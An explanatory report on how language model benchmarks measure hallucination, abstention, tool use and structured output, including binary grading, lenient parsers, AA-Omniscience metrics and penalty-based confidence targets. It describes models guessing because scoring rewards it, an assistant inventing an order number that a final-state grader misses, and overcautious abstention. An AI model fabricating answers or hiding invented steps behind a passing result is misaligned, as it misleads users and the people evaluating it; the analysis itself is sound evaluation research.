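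Even perfect agreement would not show that the bands are right. Language models wrote and rated the questions using the same rubrics, and Romero and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the correct range. A better check would be to measure how models with known tendencies perform on each question. Romero and colleagues don't measure any AI system's propensities, and they leave agents that use tools to future work.

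### How far a tendency depends on context

A single propensity score is useful only if the tendency stays reasonably stable across settings. Dong and colleagues found some stability within their own test, where nearly all the reluctant models they rechecked stayed reluctant after five rewordings. But across 18 models, the criterion on their questions had essentially no correlation with the criterion on When2Call (−0.01). Part of the apparent reluctance also came from the question format. When the researchers reversed the questions so that "No" meant acting, four models showed mainly a preference for the word "No".

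Small changes to a prompt can move a model's threshold, or criterion, a long way. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports an experiment in which models judged whether texts were written by AI. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% shifted the criterion by 1.19 on average, while sensitivity changed by only 0.14. Swapping the order of the answer options moved the criterion by 0.78. The paper concludes that the criterion is a property of the model and the prompt together.

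The harness matters as well. When Liu and colleagues ran Opus 4.7 in a different one, it correctly held back on 92.2% of the tasks it should have declined, up from 79.0%, and completed fewer of the others. (The company serving the model also changed, so the harness may not account for all of this.)

Testers can't always change readiness without also changing ability. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) varied temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, across 168,000 trials with three models. Raising it both shifted the criterion and increased sensitivity.

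Still, a change in a tendency can carry over from one test to others. Dong and colleagues retrained four models to be readier to act on the team's household-style questions, and the models also became readier to act on six other benchmarks, in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers scored. But before retraining, a model's readiness to act on one test was a poor predictor of its readiness on another, so a shop that wants to know how often its assistant will guess an order number has to measure that with its own prompt, tools and harness.

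## Why can a classical task benchmark miss these failures?

Building a test takes work and published benchmark scores are free, so a shop may well use those scores to choose its model. Suppose two models take a benchmark of 100 factual questions, and both know the same 60 answers. On the other 40 questions, the first model always replies "I don't know" and scores 60%. The second guesses, gets 10 right and gives 30 false answers, so it scores 70%. The shop can't tell from the higher score that the second model gave those false answers.

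### Under binary grading, guessing is free

The benchmark in this example uses binary grading: a correct answer earns 1 and anything else, including an abstention, earns 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best response, whatever the model believes about the question. Let $p_r$ be the probability, by the model's own lights, that the grader will accept answer $r$. The proof takes two lines:

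$$\text{expected score for answering } r = p_r, \qquad \text{expected score for abstaining} = 0$$

$$\sum_r p_r \ge 1 \;\Rightarrow\; p_r > 0 \text{ for at least one } r$$

The sum runs over finitely many plausible answers, and it is at least 1 because the grader accepts at least one of them. So some answer always has a better expected score than "I don't know".

The advantage may be tiny. A random guess at a stranger's birthday is right about once in 365 tries, but that still beats an abstention, and the 364 wrong dates cost nothing. If the test took off a point for each wrong answer, the guesser in the example would fall to 40 while the abstainer stayed at 60. (Kalai and colleagues propose stating such a penalty in the question, along with the confidence a model needs before answering.)

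The proof is about scores and doesn't show that any actual model guesses because guessing raises its score. That would require developers to train or select models by their results on such tests. There is some evidence that developers care a great deal about leaderboards. CJR's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) describes a study of Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking, which found that OpenAI, Meta and Google had privately tested many variants of their models and released only the best scores. A company that chose among variants by accuracy would tend to end up with one that guesses.

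Binary grading rewards guessing, but developers can resist that incentive. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, two of Google's Gemini 4 models gave a wrong answer in only 4% of the cases where they failed to give a fully correct one. Nearly all the rest must have been abstentions or partial answers.

### How common is binary grading?

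Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks in June 2025. They took eight from two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, and added SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard expert questions. Nine of the ten used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". These included multiple-choice tests such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, mathematics tests, and SWE-bench, where a patch either passes the software's own tests or fails.

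The exception was WildBench, in which a judge model rates replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. But this scale may reward hallucination too. A reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, while a "fair" reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a useful-looking answer with an invented fact.

Judge models can make the problem worse, even in mathematics. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that judges sometimes accept long, incorrect answers. A model that guesses at length can therefore earn a point even when its guess is wrong.

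Besides grading answers, Humanity's Last Exam asks each model how confident it is and reports a *calibration error*, which measures the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. This is useful, but it isn't a hallucination rate. A model that answered every question wrongly and gave its confidence as 0% each time would have a perfect calibration error of zero, but it would still mislead a reader who ignored the confidence figures.

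The ten benchmarks were chosen for their prominence, not at random, and one of the two leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. Some established tests do reward abstention. For example, BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions that name two people seen near a crime and ask who did it, when the text gives no evidence either way. The correct answer to these questions is that it can't be determined.

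### The test may leave out the occasion for failure

Changing the scoring can't reveal a failure if the test never puts the model in a situation where it would fail. The multiple-choice question about the broken blender gives the shop's 30-day rule, both dates and two possible answers. The model only has to reply with a letter. It needs no order number, has no tools and has no schema to follow, so the question can't test whether it would invent an order number, call the wrong tool or break a schema. A perfect score on a thousand such questions would show that the model can apply a refund rule, but not what it does when a customer forgets the order number or the database times out.

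Tests that provide tools can also leave out the difficulty of choosing among them. EnterpriseOps-Gym tests models on tasks in simulated business systems, such as personnel records and customer service software. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm's version gives the model only the tools each task requires. The original benchmark also has versions with irrelevant tools mixed in, but Artificial Analysis doesn't run them because it wants to test planning separately from the search for the right tool. This is a sensible way to isolate planning, but it gives the model few chances to pick a tool it shouldn't use.

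Another of the firm's tests, GDPval-AA, has models produce the kinds of documents that professionals write at work. The prompt tells the model that it can't interact with the user, and that it should "make reasonable assumptions when needed" and record them in a summary. When a customer leaves out an order number, a model should ask for it, but a model that fills such a gap with an assumption in this test is following its instructions. It can abandon a task it considers impossible, for instance because a required input is missing, but the prompt presents this as a last resort.

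These tests are still useful, because a model that works alone overnight has to make reasonable assumptions. But filling gaps so readily may be a serious fault in another product, and a test that always requires the model to fill them can't show whether it would hold back when it should.

### An invented step can vanish behind a correct result

Suppose a customer doesn't give the refund assistant an order number. The assistant makes one up, 48210, and retrieves a stranger's order for a toaster. The product is wrong, so it searches by the customer's email address, finds order 48213 and refunds 59 dollars. The final database is correct, so a grader that compares it with the expected one gives full marks, even though the assistant invented an order number and opened someone else's record.

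Many tests of tool use grade this way. EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA runs a set of checks on the final state of the database and ignores the exact sequence of actions. This makes sense because most tasks have more than one valid route, and requiring a particular one would fail correct work. The checks also cover unintended side effects and breaches of permissions, so they could catch a refund to the wrong customer. They are much less likely to catch an invention that leaves no trace in the database, such as a made-up number used in a failed lookup or a false statement to the customer.

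The same thing can happen when the end result is a document. In AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks, judge models grade the submitted files against pass-or-fail criteria without access to the source files. They are told to check that citations are "present, specific, and well-formed", and not to fail one just because they can't verify it. A properly formatted reference to a nonexistent page could therefore pass, much as the invented cases got past lawyers. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents, the judge is given the answer and one criterion at a time, but not the document, so a false claim can go undetected unless one of the criteria covers it.

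Test designers can close this gap if they're willing to do the checking. Artificial Analysis also runs a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, whose current version compares every submission with the source documents. A submission that contains a material hallucination scores zero on the task, even if it meets every other criterion.

### The harness can hide a formatting failure

Before anyone grades a reply, the harness has to find the answer in it. Imagine a model that picks the right option on 80 of 100 questions but writes 10 of those 80 answers in a form the parser can't read. The harness can deal with these 10 replies in several ways:

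| Treatment of the 10 unreadable replies | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Repair them | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| Count them as wrong | 70 / 100 | 70% |
| Drop them from the test | 70 / 90 | 78% |

The model behaves the same way in every row. None of the scores shows that a tenth of its replies were unreadable, the fact that matters most to a company that feeds the output to another program.

Artificial Analysis leans towards repairing badly formatted answers in its multiple-choice tests. It instructs the model to finish with a line such as "Answer: A". If the parser doesn't find that line, it tries eight other patterns in turn, including a letter in a box and the phrase "E is the correct answer". This is fair to models if the aim is to measure what they know. But a model that ignores the required format can score as well as one that follows it, and the shop's accounting software has no such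 fallback patterns.

Lenient parsing can also turn an abstention into an answer. One of the published patterns extracts whatever letter follows the words "answer is". Applied literally, it would extract "b" from "the answer is beyond me".

The firm's data analysis test, AA-AnalystAgent, takes the opposite approach. If a question requires a particular form, such as two decimal places, a right value in the wrong form counts as incorrect. This is closer to what a business would want, but a zero doesn't show whether the model calculated the wrong figure or rounded the right one to the wrong number of places. A developer would fix the rounding with a clearer instruction or a validator, but neither would do much for bad arithmetic.

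### Bench-2-CoP: do benchmarks already test hallucination?

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict much of this. It compared existing benchmarks with the capabilities and propensities listed in the EU Code of Practice and found that hallucination was the most heavily tested item on the list.

The researchers collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, leaving out benchmarks that test only coding or mathematics. Most of the questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and from BBQ. The other benchmarks were CommonsenseQA, BIG-Bench Hard, Humanity's Last Exam and TruthfulQA, whose 790 questions test whether models repeat common falsehoods.

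The collection had too many questions to label by hand, so a judge model labelled them. First, human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with every capability and propensity that each one tested. Three language models then labelled the same sample, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts. It scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini then labelled the whole collection.

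On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's questions received the hallucination label and 31.2% the unreliable-performance label. A question could have several labels, so these shares overlap. (The paper describes them as shares of the questions relevant to the Code, but its counts give 61.6% when divided by all of a benchmark's questions.) Only 191 questions in the entire collection received the tool-use label. Structured output isn't on the EU list, so the study had no label for it.

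The hallucination figure depends on which questions count as testing hallucination. MMLU supplied 88,648 of the questions labelled that way, more than four-fifths of the total, but Prandi and colleagues say it tests hallucination mostly by accident. They count a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, and acknowledge that this doesn't separate a lack of knowledge from making things up. They consider TruthfulQA a much better test, but it contributed only 738 questions.

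If every missed question counted as a hallucination, the two models from the start of this section would be compared unfairly. The model that said "I don't know" 40 times would look worse, with 40 hallucinations to the guesser's 30, even though it stated no falsehoods.

Some of the labels may also be wrong. Gemini marked 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of hallucination, and the same number as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. That is strange for academic questions that range from mathematics to the humanities. The human experts had checked only 30 questions from that benchmark, so the good overall agreement is weak evidence that its labels are correct.

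The study does show that benchmarks give models a huge number of chances to state a falsehood. Much of the material for a hallucination test therefore already exists, and it would be more useful if benchmarks recorded abstentions separately from wrong answers. The study also supports the complaint about tool use that it seemed to contradict. All six benchmarks consist of questions and answers, so even on the 191 questions labelled as tool use, a model has no tools to call unless a tester adds them.

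### What 445 benchmark papers measure

Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. A mathematics exam written in difficult English also tests English, just as a reasoning test that requires JSON output also tests the ability to produce JSON.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed how well language model benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure. The team searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for new benchmarks. Keywords and a screening model narrowed these to 522, from which 29 expert reviewers selected 445. The reviewers then recorded the claims made about what each benchmark measures, its tasks, its scoring method and the evidence given for those claims.

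| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Measured something made up of several abilities | 61.2% |
| Used exact matching for at least some scoring | 81.3% |
| Used only exact matching | 40.7% |
| Required a structured format, such as JSON, for at least some answers | 21.1% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark was valid | 53.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

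Even when a paper gave a definition, the reviewers considered it contested in 47.8% of cases. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

The prevalence of exact matching fits what Kalai and colleagues found in their much smaller survey. A grader that only compares a reply with a key gives zero to a falsehood, a badly formatted answer and an "I don't know" alike, unless the key has an entry for abstaining. The review doesn't include a count of benchmarks that give credit for abstention, so it can't confirm their figure of nine in ten.

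About four in five benchmarks don't require structured output, so they can't show whether a model handles it well. In the other 21.1%, a formatting error may lower a score meant to measure something else. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the format skill on its own, allowing retries, and checking that the parser works. They also recommend scoring the parts of a composite ability separately. One benchmark they mention measures "agentic capabilities", which include recognising what the user wants and producing structured output. A single score can't show a developer which of the two went wrong.

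The review has limits. Two reviewers who independently assessed the same 46 papers reached only moderate agreement (0.524, where 1 is perfect). The review covers only papers from 2024 or earlier and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at one of these conferences, so it misses many of the tests that matter most in late 2026.

### What the leading indexes cover in late 2026

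Most people look at an index that combines dozens of benchmarks instead of reading each result, so a behaviour that doesn't affect the index is easy to ignore. Two of the best-known indexes come from Artificial Analysis and the research group Epoch AI. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (version 5.0.1, November 2026) is a weighted average of nine tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on 59 benchmarks and ranks 264 models.

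| Behaviour | Intelligence Index | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A separate component with 5% of the weight | No separate component, but includes SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions |
| Tool use | Six of the nine tests, with 70% of the weight | Several tests of agents, such as OSWorld and Terminal-Bench |
| Structured output | No dedicated test | No dedicated test |

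The Intelligence Index added hallucination fairly recently, in version 4.0, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the leading model. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, that version replaced three tests that the top models had largely mastered with new ones, including one for recalling facts without guessing.

The current index takes two figures from AA-Omniscience. Accuracy has 10% of the total weight, and one minus the hallucination rate has 5%. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers that were not correct. Including this rate reverses the ranking of the two models in the example. The abstainer would earn 6 points for accuracy and all 5 for not hallucinating, a total of 11. The guesser would earn only 7 points, all for accuracy, because it never abstained and so its hallucination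 rate is 100%. Guessing on every unknown question would raise a model's score only if correct guesses made up more than half of the whole test.

The rest of the index gives no such reward. Humanity's Last Exam, in a revised version with 10% of the weight, still scores only correct answers, so the guesser would gain a point there. The overall figure also doesn't show how a model earned it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the model must have answered about 12 questions in every 100 wrongly. That is more than half of the 21 it didn't get right, compared with 4% for the two Gemini models. A shop might reasonably prefer either kind of model, depending on how much harm a false answer does.

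Some benchmarks now include tools. In most of the Intelligence Index, models run commands, edit software or work through files. One test, AutomationBench-AA, resembles the refund desk. It has 657 tasks in simulated versions of business software such as Gmail and Salesforce, and a model scores zero on a task if it breaks something it should have left alone. But the test counts for only 5% of the index, and it grades the final state of the software, so an invented argument lowers the score only if it affects the outcome. The index has no separate figure for how often models invent arguments.

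Structured output gets the least attention. A model must write valid calls to succeed at AutomationBench-AA, so severe formatting problems would lower its score, but neither index tests whether the values in a record are right. Tests that do, such as the one by Singh and colleagues, don't directly affect either headline number.

The Epoch index is meant to place models on a single scale of "general capability". When a model has several results on the same benchmark, for example with different amounts of reasoning, Epoch takes the highest. This is reasonable for measuring what a model can do at its best, but it removes variation that matters for studying what the model tends to do.

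Epoch also adjusts for guessing on multiple-choice tests, in a way that helps less than one might hope. It rescales the scores so that random guessing comes out at zero. With four options, random guessing gets 25% right, and the adjustment is

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 0.25}{0.75}$$

The guesser's 10 lucky answers out of 40 are exactly what chance would give with four options. The correction lowers its score from 70% to 0.60, which matches the share of answers it knows. The abstainer never guessed, but its score falls from 60% to 0.47, assuming the benchmark gives no credit for abstaining. It therefore loses about 13 points, while the guesser loses 10.

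Developers have tended to favour the same kinds of benchmark in their own reports. Prandi and colleagues reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and found MMLU results from all five companies but TruthfulQA results only from OpenAI and Microsoft. Kalai and colleagues note that Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which describes the model and its test results, included GPQA, MMLU, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. These documents date from 2025 or earlier, several model generations ago, so they are weak evidence of what the companies report today.

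## How is hallucination tested when a model answers from memory?

If the refund assistant claims that the manufacturer recalled a blender in March, it is drawing on memory (whatever the model retains from training) rather than misreading the order record. To measure how often a model makes up such facts, testers ask it questions whose answers they already know and give it no sources to consult.

### Short questions, three outcomes

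A typical question asks for the higher heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8. Because the question specifies the form of the answer, there is little doubt about whether a reply matches. The test records whether the model answers correctly, answers incorrectly or abstains.

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024 with questions assembled by hand and a suggested scoring rule that gives 1 point for a correct answer, nothing for an abstention, and a penalty for a wrong answer. Later tests have kept that rule and are meant to have harder questions.

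Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) argue in *AA-Omniscience* that testing a model without search is useful even though many products include a search tool, because a model needs knowledge to search well. For example, it has to understand an acronym before it can look up the right thing. A model that misjudges what it knows will also search when it doesn't need to and fail to search when it does. Search sometimes finds nothing useful, and Kalai and colleagues note that a binary grader still rewards a guess in that case.

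Short questions are much simpler than most of what people ask. A reply to a request for someone's biography may contain thirty claims. Kalai and colleagues would count the whole reply as an error if any claim is false, but they concede that measuring degrees of hallucination would be more natural.

### Why every model has gaps

Some questions will lie beyond any model's knowledge because some facts follow no pattern, so learning a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help a model work out anyone else's. Suppose that 20% of the birthday records in a model's training data are about people whose birthday appears there exactly once. Alan Turing estimated the chance that the next item drawn will be new as the share of the sample made up of items seen only once. So about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. More training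 data may shrink that share, but as long as many facts appear only once, others are probably missing entirely.

Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on errors. It applies to a *base model*, which has learned to imitate text but hasn't yet had the further training that makes it an assistant. For facts without a pattern, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

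The error rate is the share of the model's responses that are false, and $s$ is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer only once. $K$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 if every question asks for a birthday. $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training data.

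With 100 million examples and a single-occurrence rate of 0.20, the second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015, so the model's error rate must be at least about $0.18 - \delta$. With only a million examples, the third term grows to 0.12 and the lower bound drops to about $0.08 - \delta$. The bound is therefore useful only for very large training sets, which these models have.

Hallucination is still avoidable. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial example, a program with a database of answers and a calculator that says "I don't know" to everything else. It never errs, but it also doesn't imitate its training text, so its $\delta$ is large. Base models usually have a small $\delta$ because the standard training objective pushes it down. Later training can change that, and a model can learn to abstain on facts it never saw. A model will always have gaps in its knowledge, and a closed-book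 test can measure how often it fills them with false answers.

### How AA-Omniscience works

The first version of AA-Omniscience, from November 2025, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose fields that account for a large share of US wages and where people already use language models.

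An automated agent drafted questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded them. One draft asked, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" Many cases fit that description, so the agent narrowed the question to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because that tests familiarity with a web page rather than knowledge of Python. The team also tried the questions on models from several companies to check that the questions were hard enough.

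This approach takes little human work to extend, since people only review and validate the results. But because models set the difficulty, the scores depend partly on which models the team used. A low score means that a model is often wrong about facts that other models also found hard, not that it is usually wrong about law or medicine.

Before each question, the prompt tells the model that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A judge model then gives the reply one of four grades. For the coal question, "24.8" is correct, "28.0" is incorrect, "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but too imprecise, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

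If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the three metrics are:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets 0. In the first version, only three of the 36 models scored above 0, so a program that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort tied for the best accuracy, at 39%, but it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, so its net score was about −10.

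On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The firm says it removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had published, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or had errors. It also changed the judge model from Gemini 2.5 Flash to GPT-5.6 Luna.

Most models score lower on the new version because it has fewer easy questions, not because the models have got worse. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20. If the testers delete 40 easy questions that it answered correctly, its accuracy falls from 60% to 33% and its net score from 40 to 0. Its hallucination rate stays at 50% because that calculation excludes correct answers. The rate is therefore less sensitive to the removal of easy questions, though new or corrected questions can still change it.

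The firm has again published some of the questions. Across 86 models at launch, scores on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated (0.991) and differed by 0.2 points on average, according to Artificial Analysis. That makes the public set a good sample of the whole. If models start to score higher on the public questions than on the private ones, they have probably memorised some of the answers.

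### The ranking depends on the metric

Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum reasoning effort leads the current leaderboard. Its accuracy of 79% and net score of 67 imply that it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly and had a hallucination rate of about 57%.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives results for three other strong models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at high effort, had an accuracy of 58% and a hallucination rate of 11%. Its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, was 10 points less accurate and had a hallucination rate of 4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%, which together imply an accuracy of about 65%.

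The table adds two other ways to count errors, calculated from these results. All the shares of wrong answers are approximate.

| Model | Correct | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of right and wrong answers | Wrong, of everything not correct | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 13% | 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 7% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 21% | 50% | 48 |
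| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 4% | 4% | 46 |

Fable ranks first on accuracy and net score but last on the official hallucination rate. Opus ranks second on accuracy but gives the most false answers of the four models. Argon has the lowest accuracy but also gives the fewest false answers.

All three columns of wrong answers could reasonably be called a "hallucination rate", and for Fable they range from 12% to 57%. The second is the most useful to someone who has just received an answer, because it estimates the chance that the answer is false. The third is closer to a measure of a model's tendency to hallucinate, because it shows what the model does when it lacks the right answer. But it can make a knowledgeable model look bad, because the few questions that Fable misses are probably the hardest, and plausible errors may be harder to recognise on those questions.

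A hallucination rate is also less precise for a highly accurate model, because it is calculated only from the questions the model did not answer correctly. For Fable, that is about 630 of the 3,000 questions, so chance alone could move the rate by about four points either way. Rounding in the published figures creates more uncertainty than chance does, since an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 are consistent with any rate from about 51% to 63%.

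A low rate doesn't necessarily mean good judgement. A model that abstains on every question has a rate of zero, since $i$ is zero. Its accuracy and net score are also zero, but it would still earn the full 5 points that the firm's Intelligence Index awards for not hallucinating. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by today's standards, has the third-lowest rate on the current leaderboard, at 8%. The even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on an older Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1%. Models of that size can't store many obscure facts, so they probably achieved these rates mostly by declining to answer.

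The rate can change with a model's settings too. Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4% at medium effort, the lowest on the current leaderboard, and 11% at high effort. A company buying access to Carbon should therefore check which setting a published figure refers to.

### What should a wrong answer cost?

The net score takes off one point for each wrong answer. That is a choice, and a different penalty would change the ranking.

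Let $p$ now be the probability that a model's answer is correct, and $\lambda$ the penalty if it is wrong. An abstention scores 0, so answering is worthwhile only if its expected score is positive:

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

A tester can also start from the confidence that a model should need before it answers. If that *confidence target* is $t$, the matching penalty is

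$$\lambda = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

Substituting this into the inequality gives $p > t$. A target of 0 means no penalty, which is binary grading. A target of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, as in the net score, and a target of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. At 0.75 the formula gives 3. (The first version of the paper by Kalai and colleagues prints 2, which would match a target of two thirds.)

Of the two models, the one that scored 60% under binary grading abstained on the 40 questions it couldn't answer, while the one that scored 70% guessed, getting 10 right and 30 wrong.

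| Confidence target | Penalty | Abstaining model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −20 |

They tie at 0.25 because a quarter of the guesses were right. Guessing pays below that target and loses points above it.

In the same calculation for the four real models, Fable, Carbon and Argon all score between 42 and 44 at a target of 0.75, too close to separate given the rounding, while Opus drops to about 13. At 0.9, Argon leads with about 29, followed by Carbon with 16, Fable with −29 and Opus with roughly −90. So a company that needs as many correct answers as possible and can tolerate some errors should prefer Fable, while a company for which one wrong answer cancels out nine correct ones should prefer Argon.

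This comparison is a little unfair to Fable and Opus, because their instructions didn't mention the larger penalties. They might have abstained more often if the instructions had. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each question to state the target and the penalty. Some human exams do something similar, including several Indian entrance exams and, in earlier years, the American SAT. If the penalty is hidden, a model's score depends partly on whether its willingness to answer happens to suit that penalty. If the penalty is stated, a single model can do well at every target by answering only when its confidence is high enough. The paper calls this *behavioural calibration*.

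A tester can check for it by asking the same questions under several targets. Imagine a model that has a 96% chance of being right on each of 50 questions, 60% on another 30 and 10% on the last 20. If it judges its chances accurately and follows the instructions, these are the results to expect:

| Target | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 68 | 32 | 68 |
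| 0.5 | 80 | 66 | 14 | 52 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 48 | 2 | 42 |

If the model still answered 80 questions after the target rose from 0.5 to 0.75, it would score only 24. The test needs just the model's answers and abstentions, not stated probabilities.

Kalai and colleagues also want confidence targets in the benchmarks that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, not only in specialised hallucination tests. One small step in this direction is the Decision Index from Artificial Analysis, which includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an added option to decline.

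### Training a model to abstain

If a model guesses because training and testing reward guessing, changing the reward should make it more cautious. But the model might also withhold answers it knows.

A comparison that OpenAI published in September 2025 suggests that a model can abstain much more often and lose few correct answers. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. Per 100 questions, the newer model gave 2 fewer correct answers and 49 fewer wrong ones. It scores slightly lower under binary grading, but if each wrong answer loses one point, it scores −4 and the older model −51.

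If the two models contain roughly the same factual knowledge, the answers that the newer one withheld would have been right only about 4% of the time, so almost any penalty for wrong answers would have justified withholding them. But this wasn't a controlled experiment, because the models differ in more than how often they abstain. The newer one also still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

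Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The usual way to train a model on problems with known answers is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries many responses and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. The reward is normally 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers had the model also state its confidence $q$, a number between 0 and 1, and subtracted a penalty for misjudging it:

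$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A confident wrong answer gets a reward of −1, while a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 gets 0. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$. That maximum is $p^2$, so being right more often also increases the expected reward.

Ordinary training made the models' confidence less reliable, but the new reward made it much more reliable without reducing accuracy, including on kinds of question the models hadn't trained on. The models were trained to report confidence, not to abstain, but a developer can get the effect of abstention by withholding any answer whose stated confidence falls below a target.

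Teaching a model more facts is a less dependable way to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which extra training on new information reduced hallucination at first and then increased it.

A developer may also accept more wrong answers in exchange for higher accuracy, as Google's two Gemini 4 models show. From Argon to Carbon, accuracy rose by 10 points and wrong answers rose from about 2% to 5% of all questions. The net score rose by 8 points, but it would have fallen with a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer.

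### Objections to scoring with penalties

The most obvious danger of penalties is that models will refuse too often. A model that responds "I don't know" to a simple question it could answer correctly doesn't help the customer who asked. The net score discourages this somewhat, because a model gives up a point for each correct answer it withholds. But the score can't show whether Argon abstained on half the questions because it lacked the answers or because it was too cautious.

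A second run would help. The tester could take the questions on which a model abstained and ask them again with a target of 0, telling it to make its best guess. If it gets 10 of 40 right, then abstaining was the better choice at a target of 0.5. If it gets 30 right, it was far too cautious. (Being right on a guess isn't quite the same as knowing, but the penalty formula depends only on the chance of being right.)

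Another complaint is that the size of the penalty is arbitrary, as any single number would be. With a penalty of 1, a model can raise its expected score by answering when it is only 51% sure, which seems reckless for the medical and legal questions in AA-Omniscience. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but think this is impractical for a general benchmark because the harm depends on the application and its users. They argue that even a randomly chosen confidence target gives a fair test if the model is told what it is.

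A company with one application can do better. Suppose that it costs the shop 4 dollars to pass a question to a member of staff and 36 dollars on average to put right a false answer. Letting the assistant answer is cheaper only if

$$36(1-p) < 4 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{8}{9} \approx 0.89$$

The shop's confidence target is therefore about 0.89, with a penalty of 8. If a benchmark publishes the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, the shop can apply this penalty itself, even if the testers would penalize errors differently.

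Even then, the shop has to treat all wrong answers alike, although giving 28.0 for the heating value of coal coke may be harmless in a quiz and expensive in a power station. Grading with only three outcomes also leaves little room for the many ways people express doubt. "Sometime in autumn" is a useful reply to a question about a birthday, but it is neither a full answer nor an abstention. AA-Omniscience might grade it as partially correct, but all three of its metrics count a partial answer the same as an abstention, so the model would get no credit for what it knew.

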